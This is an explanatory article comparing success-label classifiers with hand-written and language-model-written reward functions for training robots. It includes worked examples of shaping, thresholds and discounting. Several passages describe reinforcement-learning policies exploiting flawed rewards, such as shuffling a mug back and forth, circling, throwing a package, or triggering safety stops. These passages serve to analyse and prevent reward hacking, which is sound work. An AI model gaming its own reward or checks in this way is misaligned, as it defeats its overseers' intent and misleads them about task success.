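# Success and failure labels versus hand-written reward functions for training robots and other embodied agents

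## What a reward is, and how a success label differs from reward code

Reinforcement learning trains a robot, or any other agent with a real or simulated body, by trial and error. The agent acts, a number called the reward scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In the basic procedure, only the reward defines the task, so an error in the reward changes what the agent is trained to do. An engineer can write a program that computes the reward, or people can label attempts as successes or failures and a model trained on those labels can supply it.

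### A mug and a coaster

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster. In the simulated version, the arm's hand moves in a flat plane above a table, and the mug starts at a random spot in a 20 by 15 cm area. An attempt counts as a success if the mug ends within 3 cm of the goal. The arm's only input is a 48 by 48 pixel camera image.

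The policy is the learned rule the agent uses to choose its actions. Here it is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs a movement of the hand. An episode is one attempt at the task, from reset to end, made up of many short steps. At each step, the policy selects a movement, the hand moves, and the algorithm receives a reward.

Engineers also distinguish the state, the full physical situation including the mug's exact position, from the observation, which is what the sensors deliver. In a simulator, reward code can read the mug's coordinates directly even though the policy receives only pixels. On a real table, reward code can get those coordinates only if someone installs a tracking system.

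The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Singh and colleagues set it to 0.99. Suppose the reward is 1 at the step when the mug reaches the coaster, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. Success at step 20 then gives a return of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Success at step 50 gives about 0.61, and failure gives 0. The expected return is the average over many episodes, which vary because the mug starts in a different place each time. A policy that succeeds at step 20 in half of its episodes and fails in the rest has an expected return of about 0.41.

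Many algorithms, including the one in the mug experiments, also train a value function, which estimates the future reward from a given state. The algorithm can use this estimate to reinforce a good early push even though the reward comes many steps later.

### Who judges, and how often

The judgement behind a reward can come from a program or from people who label outcomes. How often the reward signal comes is a separate question, though discussions often merge the two. A sparse reward is zero except when the agent achieves the task. A dense reward changes on most steps, so it guides the agent before it succeeds.

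*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classifies rewards only by whether they are sparse or dense. According to the paper, sparse rewards are simple and stable but give no feedback before the task is complete. Dense rewards speed up exploration, but inaccurate ones can lead a policy to states that look right but are failures. The paper's example of a sparse reward is a trained success classifier, a model that has learned from success labels for one task. Success labels can also produce dense rewards, and hand-written code can produce either kind.

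Code can produce both a sparse and a dense reward for the same task. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simulated task in which an arm pushes a block to a target on a table. The Farama Foundation's current documentation, *Push*, describes two rewards for it. The sparse reward is −1 while the block is 5 cm or more from the target and 0 once it is closer. The dense reward is the negative of the distance to the target in metres. If the arm moves the block from 20 cm away to 10 cm away, the sparse reward stays at −1 and the dense reward rises from −0.20 to −0.10. At 4 cm, the sparse reward is 0 and the dense reward is −0.04.

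Using rewards of −1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1 makes no difference here. Every episode lasts 50 steps by default, so adding 1 to each reward raises all returns by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

Other dense reward code is more elaborate. According to *RDA* (2026), which compares machine-generated rewards with human ones, the dense rewards in the ManiSkill benchmark typically combine distance terms with a bonus for success. Those in HumanoidBench, a benchmark for simulated humanoid robots, add up terms for tracking an object, keeping balance and approaching the goal. Adding this kind of guidance to speed up learning is called shaping.

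Labels can also produce both kinds of reward. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) trained a real robot arm on insertion tasks such as fitting a memory module. Its success classifier gives each observation a score between 0 and 1. The reward is sparse because it is 1 if the score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

Singh and colleagues left out the threshold and used the logarithm of the classifier's success probability as the reward. If a push leaves the mug well short of the coaster but raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.10, the reward still rises from about −4.6 to −2.3, even though the classifier learned from yes-or-no labels. How much guidance this gives depends on how smoothly the probability changes. Neural networks often switch abruptly from "no" to "yes", which makes the reward effectively sparse. To make the change more gradual, they also trained the classifier on blends of two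 images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. This greatly improved performance at opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly lowered it at pushing the mug.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a dense reward from yes-or-no labels in a different way. Its model estimates, at every step, the probability that the episode will eventually succeed, given what has happened so far. In the previous section's terms, this is the value function of a reward of 1 for final success, without discounting.

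Wu and colleagues subtract 1 from the estimate before using it as a reward, because a positive reward at every step can favour taking longer. Without the subtraction, fifty steps at a probability of 0.6 would add up to 30, and twenty steps at 0.9 to only 18. After the subtraction, the totals are −20 and −2, so the shorter, more promising episode scores higher.

| Who judges | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
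|---|---|---|
| Code | −1 until the block is within 5 cm of the target, then 0 (Farama Foundation) | Minus the distance from block to target (Farama Foundation) |
| A model trained on success labels | 1 if the classifier's output exceeds 0.85, otherwise 0 (Johannsmeier and Narang) | Logarithm of the success probability (Singh and colleagues); estimated probability of eventual success, minus 1 (Wu and colleagues) |

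The table's rows can overlap, because code can produce the labels in a simulator. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, used a program to label simulated episodes and then trained a model to predict those labels from video. Such an experiment shows how well a model learns from labels, but provides little evidence of how people would have labelled the same episodes.

### What people can label

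The smallest thing a person can label is a single frame. During training with a real mug, the user of Singh and colleagues' system viewed 25 images, one at a time, and labeled whether each showed a success. A single frame is enough when success depends only on the final arrangement of objects, but not for a task such as shaking a bottle, where success depends on the movement.

A person watching a video can instead mark the first moment of success. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) uses such annotations, sometimes from several raters per episode. When raters disagree, the majority decides whether the episode succeeded. The moment of success is the median of the first success frames the raters marked, and later frames also count as success unless the agent undoes the task.

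People can also label short clips. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) evaluates surgical-robot policies in generated video, and its researchers labelled 2,310 clips of 32 frames each. They needed a third label besides "success" and "no success" because generated video sometimes contains physically impossible events, such as a gripper passing through an object. An episode passes only if a success comes before any such anomaly.

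Finally, one label can cover a whole episode, as in *RoboJev* (2026), an openly released judge of robot success trained on one success-or-failure label per trajectory. This takes the least work per episode, but it requires a stated rule for when the goal must be met. Suppose the mug slides onto the coaster and off the other side. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots with rewards from a video-and-language model, counts an evaluation episode as successful if the condition holds at any step, so the sliding mug would be a success. Singh and colleagues' simulated test uses the final position, so the same episode would be a failure.

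One labelled episode usually becomes several training examples. Du and colleagues cut each video into non-overlapping clips of 211 frames, about seven seconds, and keep eight frames from each. They pair every clip with a question, such as whether the robot placed the object, and the answer is "yes" if the clip ends in success frames and "no" otherwise.

Suppose a mug episode lasts 844 frames and three raters put the first success at frames 500, 520 and 560, for a median of 520. The episode yields four clips, ending at frames 211, 422, 633 and 844. The answer is no for the first two clips, which end before the median, and yes for the last two. In Du and colleagues' simulated household, 546,887 episodes became 1,421,111 clips in this way, about 2.6 per episode.

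One episode can also provide labels for several tasks. In the same work, annotators judged each of 101,789 robot demonstrations against six tasks: inserting or removing a small, medium or large gear. A video showing success at one task can therefore be used as an example of failure at the others.

Wu and colleagues get a training target for every step from a single label at the end of the episode. At the last step, the target is the label itself, 1 or 0, though they sometimes soften it for failed episodes. At each earlier step, the target is the estimate from a slowly updated copy of the model that is also given the next observation. With repeated training, the final label affects the targets of earlier and earlier steps.

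But none of these methods adds human judgement. If the raters in the mug example had mistakenly marked success at frame 400, the second clip would have had a wrong "yes" label too.

### False positives, false negatives and balanced accuracy

A judge of success can score a failure as a success (a false positive) or a success as a failure (a false negative). Code can make these errors too. For example, a test that checks only whether the mug is within 3 cm of the goal would pass a mug lying on its side.

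Accuracy is a poor measure of a success classifier when successes are rare. Suppose a robot arm makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 10. A classifier that always outputs "failure" is 90% accurate but useless as a reward. A classifier that recognises 8 of the 10 successes and 81 of the 90 failures is more useful, but its accuracy is slightly lower, at 89%.

Balanced accuracy corrects this by averaging the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly. The classifier that always outputs "failure" gets (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the score of random guessing. The other gets (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%. Du and colleagues report balanced accuracy for this reason. They put the human level on their household tasks at about 88%, rather than 100%, because raters disagree with one another.

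In a diagnostic test, Liu and colleagues asked a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text and can answer questions about an image, whether a robot had closed a tap. When the robot's arm was far from where an expert's arm would be, the model was right for 80% of the failures but only 20% of the successes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 50%. It answered "success" for one image in five whether or not the tap was closed, so its answers gave no information about the tap. When the arm was close to the expert's position, the model judged every image correctly.

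Balanced accuracy can also mislead, because a classifier that scores well on it can still give more than half of its rewards to failures. The classifier with 85% in the mug example outputs "success" 17 times, for 8 real successes and 9 failures. Combining clip labels into one label for the whole episode can increase the error. For household tasks, Du and colleagues count an episode as a success if any of its clips is labeled a success. If a failed episode had ten clips, each with an independent 5% chance of a false positive, it would be labeled a success 40% of the time.

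During training, a false negative withholds reward from a good attempt, while a false positive rewards a bad one. The algorithm steers the policy towards high reward, so the policy may repeat the rewarded failure. Singh and colleagues therefore identify false positives as the cause of classifier exploitation, in which a policy reaches states that the classifier wrongly scores as success.

### Three views of where the reward should come from

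One view is that an engineer or a language model should write the reward as code, which can guide the policy at every step. A second is that people should judge only whether an attempt succeeded, and a model should learn the reward from those labels, since, as Singh and colleagues argue, recognising success is often easier than programming a test for it. The third is that labels should record more than success or failure. Lee and colleagues, for example, use a progress score from 1 to 5.

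The disagreement is partly about how many attempts the arm needs to learn to push the mug reliably. It is also about whether a policy can exploit the reward by collecting it while the mug stays off the coaster, and how much harm a wrong label or a faulty line of code does. The last question is whether the same reward still works when the camera moves or when the task is to shelve a book.

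## The case for writing the reward by hand

Reward code takes little compute to run in a simulator, because the simulator already holds the exact position and speed of every object. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) describes using a single graphics card to train legged robots to walk, with 8,192 simulated copies running side by side. Each copy takes 24 steps between policy updates, and training lasts up to 800 updates. That makes up to about 157 million steps, or 36 days of robot time at 0.02 seconds per step, and every step needs a reward.

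People could not label that many steps, and a large trained model would be slow at scoring them. In the RDA paper, *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) argue that large reward models need too much compute to run in simulators of this kind and are hard to correct once a policy misbehaves. An engineer can read reward code and change a line of it. Code can also guide the policy from the first step and penalize things that a success label leaves out, such as a hard landing or a wasteful movement.

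### A walking reward, term by term

*Bridging the Gap* lists its rewards in full. One is for Anymal, a four-legged robot with 12 powered joints, which has to follow a commanded velocity over rough ground. At every time step, the code adds up nine terms. The table gives their weights and works through an invented example in which the robot is commanded to walk forward at 1 m/s without turning and is walking at 0.8 m/s.

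| Term | What the code computes | Weight | Invented value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal velocity | exp(−error² / 0.25) | 1.0 | 0.2 m/s too slow | +0.852 |
| Turning speed | exp(−error² / 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.1 rad/s off | +0.480 |
| Foot air time | A measure of how long the feet stay off the ground | 0.125 | 0.2 | +0.025 |
| Vertical speed | Speed squared | −2.0 | 0.1 m/s | −0.020 |
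| Roll and pitch | Sum of the squared rates | −0.05 | 0.3 rad/s each | −0.009 |
| Joint torque | Sum of squares over the joints | −0.00001 | 20 N·m each | −0.048 |
| Joint acceleration | Sum of squares over the joints | −0.00000025 | 100 rad/s² each | −0.030 |
| Change of action since the last step | Sum of squares over the joints | −0.01 | 0.1 each | −0.001 |
| Unwanted contact | Number of contacts by the wrong body parts | −1.0 | None | 0 |

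The total is about 1.25, almost all of it from the first two terms. The velocity term guides a robot even before it starts to walk. It gives 0.018 for standing still, 0.039 for moving at 0.1 m/s, and 0.37 for moving at 0.5 m/s, while a success label would be "no" at all three speeds.

An engineer can also use the table to check the reward with a calculator before training starts. If one wrong body part touches the ground, the total falls from 1.25 to 0.25. A robot that ignores the command and stands still gets 0.018 for its velocity and the full 0.5 for not turning, or about 0.52, minus a small penalty for the torque it needs to stay up. The reward at this step is therefore about twice as high for standing still as for walking with one bad contact. If that looks wrong, the engineer can lower the contact weight.

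The weights differ between robots. *Bridging the Gap* uses a torque weight for three four-legged Unitree models that is 20 times as large as the one for Anymal. For two humanoids, the code subtracts 200 when an episode ends in failure. The reward for one of these humanoids, the G1, has 18 weights, and the paper reports that high rewards did not always correspond to natural movement. Reading every term is therefore not enough to predict the behavior they will produce together.

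Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, address this problem with a reward of fewer than ten terms. They note that humanoid rewards often have more than 20, which makes the weights hard to tune. Their reward function rewards following the commanded velocity, lifting the feet and not falling, and penalizes extreme joint positions, badly placed feet, a leaning torso and abrupt actions. The penalties start small and grow during training so that they do not discourage early attempts. With this reward, two humanoid models learned to walk in simulation in 15 minutes on one graphics card.

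### Putting a price on force and effort

A video frame shows whether a robot is upright, but not how much force is on its feet. In a simulator, code can read that force and penalize it. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot, subtracts 0.00002 times the squared force on each foot from the reward. A force of 100 N lowers the reward by 0.2 points and a force of 200 N lowers it by 0.8, so one heavy impact is penalized more than several light ones.

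A reward can also apply a penalty only above a limit. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) penalises the combined vertical force on a humanoid's feet only above 500 N. The excess is capped at 400 N, so a landing at 700 N counts as 200 and one at 1,000 N counts as 400. The same reward penalises joints that come too close to their maximum torque, with a weight of −100. If the threshold were 80% of the maximum, a joint working at 90% would reduce the reward by 10 per step, while the weight for following the commanded speed is only 1.

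A penalty term in a hand-written reward discourages a policy from exceeding a limit, but the policy can still exceed it if doing so gains more reward from other terms. A person labelling video could mark a landing that looks bad as a failure, but could not apply a 500 N force threshold without a force reading alongside the video.

### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding guidance to a reward can change which policy is best. Suppose the mug has to travel 20 cm to the coaster, and the code gives 1 point for success and 1 point for each centimetre the mug moves nearer, with no penalty for moving away. Without discounting, pushing the mug straight to the coaster earns 21 points. An arm that pushes the mug 1 cm forward and pulls it 1 cm back earns 1 point each time. If each movement takes one step, the arm can do this 25 times in a 50-step episode and earn 25 points without delivering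 the mug.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of guidance that avoids this. The engineer chooses a potential Φ, which is a function that gives every state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. At each step the code adds the following to the original reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. Take γ = 1 and let Φ be minus the distance in centimetres. Moving the mug from 20 cm to 19 cm gives a reward of −19 − (−20) = 1. Moving it back gives −20 − (−19) = −1, so the loop now gives a total of 0.

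With γ = 0.99, the arm gains nothing by moving the mug back and forth, because the same loop gives a total reward of about 0.4 and leaving the mug at 20 cm for two steps also gives about 0.4.

The general argument is short. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted payments add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If Φ is 0 at the end of every episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That depends on where the mug started, which the policy does not control. From any given start, the guidance therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

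Klassen (2016), in seminar slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that this holds for every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one.

The requirement that Φ be 0 at the end of every episode is easy to overlook. Suppose the code leaves Φ at minus the distance when time runs out, again with γ = 1. One policy always stops the mug 1 cm short and collects 19 points. Another delivers the mug in half of its episodes and leaves it untouched in the others, averaging 10.5 points, so the policy that never succeeds scores higher. If the code sets Φ to 0 at the end of every episode, both policies receive 20 points of guidance, and the policy that sometimes succeeds scores higher, with 20.5 points against 20.

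Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change not of this form, other than rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy the best one in some task. In Klassen's example, a cyclist loses 1 point per step, receives 100 at the goal, and gets a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. Going forward and back again earns 1 point in total, and the cyclist can repeat it without limit. He quotes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist circled its starting point for much the same reason.

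The theorem leaves the choice of Φ open, but that choice affects how fast the policy learns. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the value function of the best policy. Knowing that function would mean the task was already solved, so an engineer can only approximate it. For example, in a grid world where a move succeeds 80% of the time, the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8 is a fair estimate of the steps remaining, and the negative of that estimate can serve as the potential. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potential to set the initial value estimates. A good potential therefore starts the agent with better estimates, and the agent can correct any errors in them from experience.

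The guarantee concerns the best possible policy, which a real training run may never reach. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) compares ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid that learns to run. In its experiments, the potential-based form sped up learning only marginally, but its terms tolerated changes of scale much better, which is useful to an engineer who has to choose the weights.

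None of the nine Anymal terms has the potential form. The velocity terms define the task, and the penalties for torque and contact are meant to change which way of walking is best. The theorem applies to guidance towards a goal that another reward already defines, so engineers can't use it to check whether a torque weight is right.

### Getting the positions on a real robot

The main objection to reward code is that its inputs are hard to obtain outside a simulator. On a real table, a mug's distance from a coaster has to be measured with added sensors or a separate vision system, and any error in that measurement becomes an error in the reward.

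The required precision can be high. In PlugCharger, a simulated ManiSkill task, an arm must insert a charger into a socket, and it succeeds only if the charger is within 5 mm and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its target pose. Code that relied on a vision system with an error of 1 cm could not apply this test. The objection is weaker for walking, because sensors inside the robot measure many of the quantities in the reward, such as joint angles and speeds.

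One reply is to add the instruments. *Learning Ball Acquisition on a Physical Robot*, from 2004, used an Aibo, a small four-legged robot with a camera in its nose. Its software detected an orange ball by colour at 25 frames per second. The captured ball was out of the camera's view, so a noisy infrared sensor in the chest had to confirm the capture. This arrangement worked because the ball was orange and always ended up in the same place. A mug or a charger would need a different detector.

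The more common approach today is to compute the reward only in simulation and then move the finished policy to the robot. There, the policy still needs observations but no longer needs a reward. *OIL* (2026) trains a humanoid to handle objects with a reward that includes the object's position, with a weight of 0.2 for tracking it and 0.2 for a proximity bonus. In video demonstrations, the resulting policies performed several kinds of object handling on a physical Digit V3 humanoid without further training. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* also tested its walking policy on a real robot, including its response to pushes.

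This moves the work from the reward to the simulator. Seo and colleagues describe the usual cycle, in which engineers train a policy in simulation, try it on the robot, find that the robot or its sensors behave differently from the model, correct the simulator and train again from the beginning, until the policy is reliable. To make the policy less sensitive to such differences, Seo and colleagues vary friction, mass and delays during training and push the simulated robots every few seconds. Their 15-minute training runs shorten each round of the cycle, but engineers still have to find out what the simulator got wrong.

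Transfer also leaves the robot without a reward for further learning on hardware. *Bridging the Gap* proposes such fine-tuning as future work. For a task with objects, fine-tuning would again require measuring where they are.

### Reward code written by language models

Choosing the terms and weights takes much trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results could be better. The paper's system, also called Eureka, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to design the rewards instead.

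Eureka gives the language model a description of the task and the simulator's source code, but no existing reward. The model writes 16 reward programs, some of which may not run. The system trains a policy with each working program and scores each policy with a separate measure of task performance, which the paper calls the fitness function. It then returns the best program to the language model with a written summary of how each reward term changed during training, and asks for 16 revised programs. If a term's value never changed, for example, the model can rescale or replace the term. Each run has five such rounds, and Ma and colleagues made five runs per task, for up to 400 programs per task.

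The Eureka paper reports that the system's reward code did better than rewards written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which covered 10 kinds of robot. The detailed results show that it matched or beat the experts on 24 tasks, which is 83% of 29, so the headline figure seems to include ties. Eureka also had the advantage of keeping the best of hundreds of programs for each task, while the experts had only one. However, engineers had tuned the training settings to suit the experts' rewards.

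Ma and colleagues started Eureka's search from a human-written reward, and in every task where they tried this, the result outperformed both the human reward and the one Eureka found without it. They suggest that engineers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. If so, the case for reward code does not depend on engineers finding the right weights without help.

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues object to how such a search selects reward code. A success rate shows whether a policy completed its task, but not how. In their test, a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Reward code from Eureka's method produced a policy that threw the package instead. Success rates and reward statistics alone give no basis for rejecting that policy, and they can be identical for two different failures.

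The Reward Design Agent adds video feedback to the process of writing rewards. GPT-5 first divides the instruction into subtasks and writes reward programs with terms for each subtask. After a policy is trained on each program, GPT-5 processes video of three episodes per program and scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, with an explanation. The program with the highest average score goes into the next round, and GPT-5 revises the subtasks and the code based on what went wrong.

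In one round, the humanoid reached the target by leaning its torso on the package. The code had rewarded hand contact and forward motion separately, and the reward for motion outweighed the reward for contact. GPT-5 rewrote the code to multiply the forward motion reward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the hands score 0.9 and 0.1, the multiplier is 0.1, whereas the average would be 0.5, so pushing with one hand now brings little reward. An engineer can read the few changed lines and see why they should work.

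Lee, Subramanian and colleagues compared the Reward Design Agent with Eureka on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and 4 tasks from HumanoidBench. They measured the success rate and scored alignment, meaning how closely the behaviour followed the instruction, from 0 to 1. The difference on ManiSkill was small. The Reward Design Agent reached 90% success and an alignment of 0.95, against 87% and 0.87 for Eureka, while the benchmark's own dense rewards reached 74% and 0.68. On HumanoidBench, alignment was 0.70 for the Reward Design Agent and 0.47 for Eureka, but the Reward Design Agent's success rate was 42%, slightly below Eureka's. In the Reinforcement Learning Journal version, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues say their contribution is better alignment rather than more success.

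To limit bias, the alignment scores came from GPT-4.1 rather than the language model that wrote the code. The comparison may still favour the Reward Design Agent, because it selects its programs using a similar model's judgement of video and Eureka does not. Human ratings would be stronger evidence.

The search also takes a lot of compute, because every candidate program needs its own training run. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues put it at 20 to 40 GPU hours for a ManiSkill task and 240 to 360 for a HumanoidBench task. The finished reward still takes little compute to run at each step.

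Eureka and the Reward Design Agent both need a success test that someone else has written. On the 20 two-handed tasks in Eureka's evaluation, the fitness function is a yes-or-no success test that came with the benchmark. The Reward Design Agent gives GPT-5 the simulator's success condition and asks for a large bonus when that condition holds. In its first reward for PlugCharger, the bonus is 8 points, while all the other terms together can add at most 6.8. The condition takes two lines of code in simulation because the charger's exact pose is available, but at a real socket someone or something still has to judge whether the charger is plugged in.

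## The case for training a classifier on success and failure labels

The case for success labels is that people can often recognise success even when nobody can write a reliable test for it, and a model can learn from their judgements. For example, a person can see that a charger is in its socket without measuring its position.

Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of reward in *SERL*, a software package for training real robots. In one task, an arm inserts a component into a circuit board. The arm holds the component rigidly, so the gripper's position also gives the component's position, and a hand-written test was enough. In another, the arm presses a flexible cable into a tight clip. The gripper's position does not determine where the rest of the cable lies, so reward code would first need a vision system to locate the cable. They instead trained a success classifier on camera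 images.

Labels can also cover many acceptable outcomes without anyone listing them. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system built on SERL. In one task, a robot flips an object in a pan, and a flip succeeds wherever in the pan the object comes to rest. Code that checks for success would need the object's position and orientation, and an earlier pan-flipping robot cited in the paper relied on a motion-capture system. The HIL-SERL classifier uses images from a wrist camera that the policy already needs, and its training images only have to show the flipped object in different places.

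Because this reward needs only cameras, the arm can learn and keep improving on the real task, and nobody has to simulate the contact between a connector and its pins. However, the classifier cannot detect anything that the images don't show. When HIL-SERL trains an arm to insert a memory module, the policy receives force readings but the classifier receives only images. Pushing too hard therefore doesn't lower the reward unless the result is visible, for example because the module tilts in the gripper.

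### From button presses to a classifier

In HIL-SERL, the operator first chooses camera views that show the outcome, crops them to the relevant area and shrinks them to 128 by 128 pixels. The operator then steers the arm through the task with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller for 3D movement, and clicks its button when the task succeeds. Success frames get the label 1 and all others get 0. About ten attempts of ten seconds each provide roughly 200 success frames and 1,000 failure frames, and collecting them takes around five minutes.

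The classifier is a neural network that gives each image a score f and converts it into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ). Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here N is the number of frames, yᵢ is the label of frame i, and pᵢ is the classifier's probability that frame i shows a success. A success frame adds 0.11 to the sum if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives it 0.1. A failure frame adds 2.30 at 0.9 and 0.11 at 0.1. Confident mistakes add the most. For example, a failure frame with a probability of 0.99 adds 4.61.

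A set of 1,200 images is small for training an image network from scratch, so HIL-SERL adds two layers to ResNet-10, a small network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Training takes 100 iterations. In PAKT, Johannsmeier and Narang use the same method and keep ResNet-10 frozen, so training changes only the added layers.

If the failure frames all show the memory module far from its slot, a classifier can fit the labels just by detecting whether the module is close. Johannsmeier and Narang deliberately recorded near misses, such as a module that was only partly inserted, sat unevenly or touched the wrong slot. They credit these frames with reducing false positives. For each task they collected about 3,000 failure frames and 1,500 success frames. The operator marked success frames by holding down a button for as long as the success lasted.

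The ratio of failures to successes in the training data also affects the classifier's probabilities. Suppose a well-fitted classifier trained on two failures per success, as in PAKT, gives an ambiguous image a probability of 0.50. With five failures per success, as in HIL-SERL, the same image would get about 0.29. A threshold that works for one dataset may therefore be too strict or too lenient for another.

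HIL-SERL's classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate on their evaluation frames. If those frames had the same mix of successes and failures as the training frames, a classifier that always output "failure" would have scored 83%, so the figures are less impressive than they look. For some tasks, the operators also recorded extra frames of the kinds the classifier got wrong.

### Three ways to turn a probability into a reward

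The reward can be the probability itself, its logarithm, or 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The table uses PAKT's threshold of 0.85.

| Probability of success, p | Reward p | Reward log p | Threshold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 1 |

With p as the reward, a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 adds only 0.09, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.4, so the policy gets little guidance until it is close to success. With log p, the first rise adds 2.30 and the second adds 0.59. This helps at the start of training, when almost every attempt has a probability near zero. Luo, Hu and colleagues define SERL's classifier reward as log p, as Singh and colleagues did for the mug.

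The logarithm also magnifies some errors, because it has no lower limit. If the classifier wrongly gives a success a probability of 0.0001, the reward is −9.21 instead of about 0. If the reward were p itself, the same mistake would lower it by about 1.

Applying a threshold to the classifier's success probability produces a yes-or-no reward, which HIL-SERL and PAKT both use. This reward gives the robot no guidance before it succeeds, but it is insensitive to most errors in the probability. If the threshold is above 0.5, for example, an arm gets no reward for raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.5 in a way unrelated to the task. RLinf's *Reward Model Guide*, the documentation for a software framework that trains robots, describes a mix of thresholding and using the probability directly as the reward. Its code sets probabilities below the threshold to 0 and leaves higher ones unchanged.

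### What happens when success ends the episode

The choice between these conversions depends on when an episode ends. Suppose the reward at each step is p and success ends the episode. An arm that holds the mug just short of the coaster, where p is 0.8, earns 40 points over 50 steps without discounting, but finishing on the next step earns only about 1.

Ordinary discounting does not solve this. With PAKT's discount factor of 0.97, hovering still earns about 21 points. The factor would have to fall to about 0.2 for finishing to earn as much as hovering, and then a reward only ten steps away would be worth almost nothing.

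In *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy Learning*, Mouliets, Ferrané and Cuayáhuitl (2021) trained a simulated Pepper, a humanoid robot, to grab and lift a cube. They trained a classifier on 6,400 labelled images and used its confidence as the reward. They found that the robot earned less reward if it finished sooner. One policy averaged 2.50 points and lifted the cube in 80% of its attempts, while another averaged 1.83 points and succeeded in 97%. They therefore treated the success rate as the more reliable measure. The two policies received different inputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, but it shows that a policy can earn more reward while succeeding less often.

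With log p as the reward, hovering at p = 0.8 loses 0.22 points per step, or about 11 over 50 steps, while finishing loses almost nothing. That removes the advantage of hovering, but every step before success now has a negative reward, so ending the episode early for any reason limits the loss. Suppose a safety stop ends the episode when the arm leaves its workspace. A successful attempt might spend ten steps at p = 0.01, five at 0.1 and five at 0.5, for a total of −61. An arm that leaves the workspace after two steps at 0.01 gets −9.2, so the algorithm would favour the policy that triggers the safety stop.

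Fixed-length episodes avoid both problems. With p as the reward over 50 steps, an arm that hovers throughout earns a total of 40, but an arm that hovers for 10 steps and then leaves the mug on the coaster for the remaining 40 steps earns about 48. With log p as the reward, the arm can no longer avoid negative rewards by ending the episode early.

Another solution is to give a reward of 1 when the classifier's score reaches a threshold, and to end the episode at that point. If the threshold is 0.85, a policy earns nothing by hovering at a score of 0.8. Because the first detected success ends the episode, the policy can earn at most 1 point, and its expected return without discounting equals the probability that the classifier detects a success. A safety stop earns 0, like any other failure. RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)*, a guide to training a widely used research arm,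 uses this method with an example threshold of 0.8. The classifier's output both sets the reward and triggers the reset.

Discounting then favours speed, although the labels contain no information about time. HIL-SERL's policy for the memory module acts ten times per second and takes 4.8 seconds on average. With a discount factor of 0.97, a success after 48 steps is worth 0.23. The policy trained by imitation took 8.3 seconds, and a success after 83 steps would be worth 0.08. Luo, Xu and colleagues attribute their policies' shorter times to discounting.

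Subtracting 1 from the estimate, as Wu and colleagues do, also keeps graded guidance without rewarding delay. *Robometer* (2026), which trains one reward model for many tasks, likewise subtracts 1 point for every step before success and adds a prediction between 0 and 1. A robot that stays at a prediction of 0.8 therefore loses 0.2 points per step, and only the final step of a success can bring a positive reward. The episode ends when the model's separate estimate of success exceeds 0.6, or after 240 steps.

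### Results on real robots

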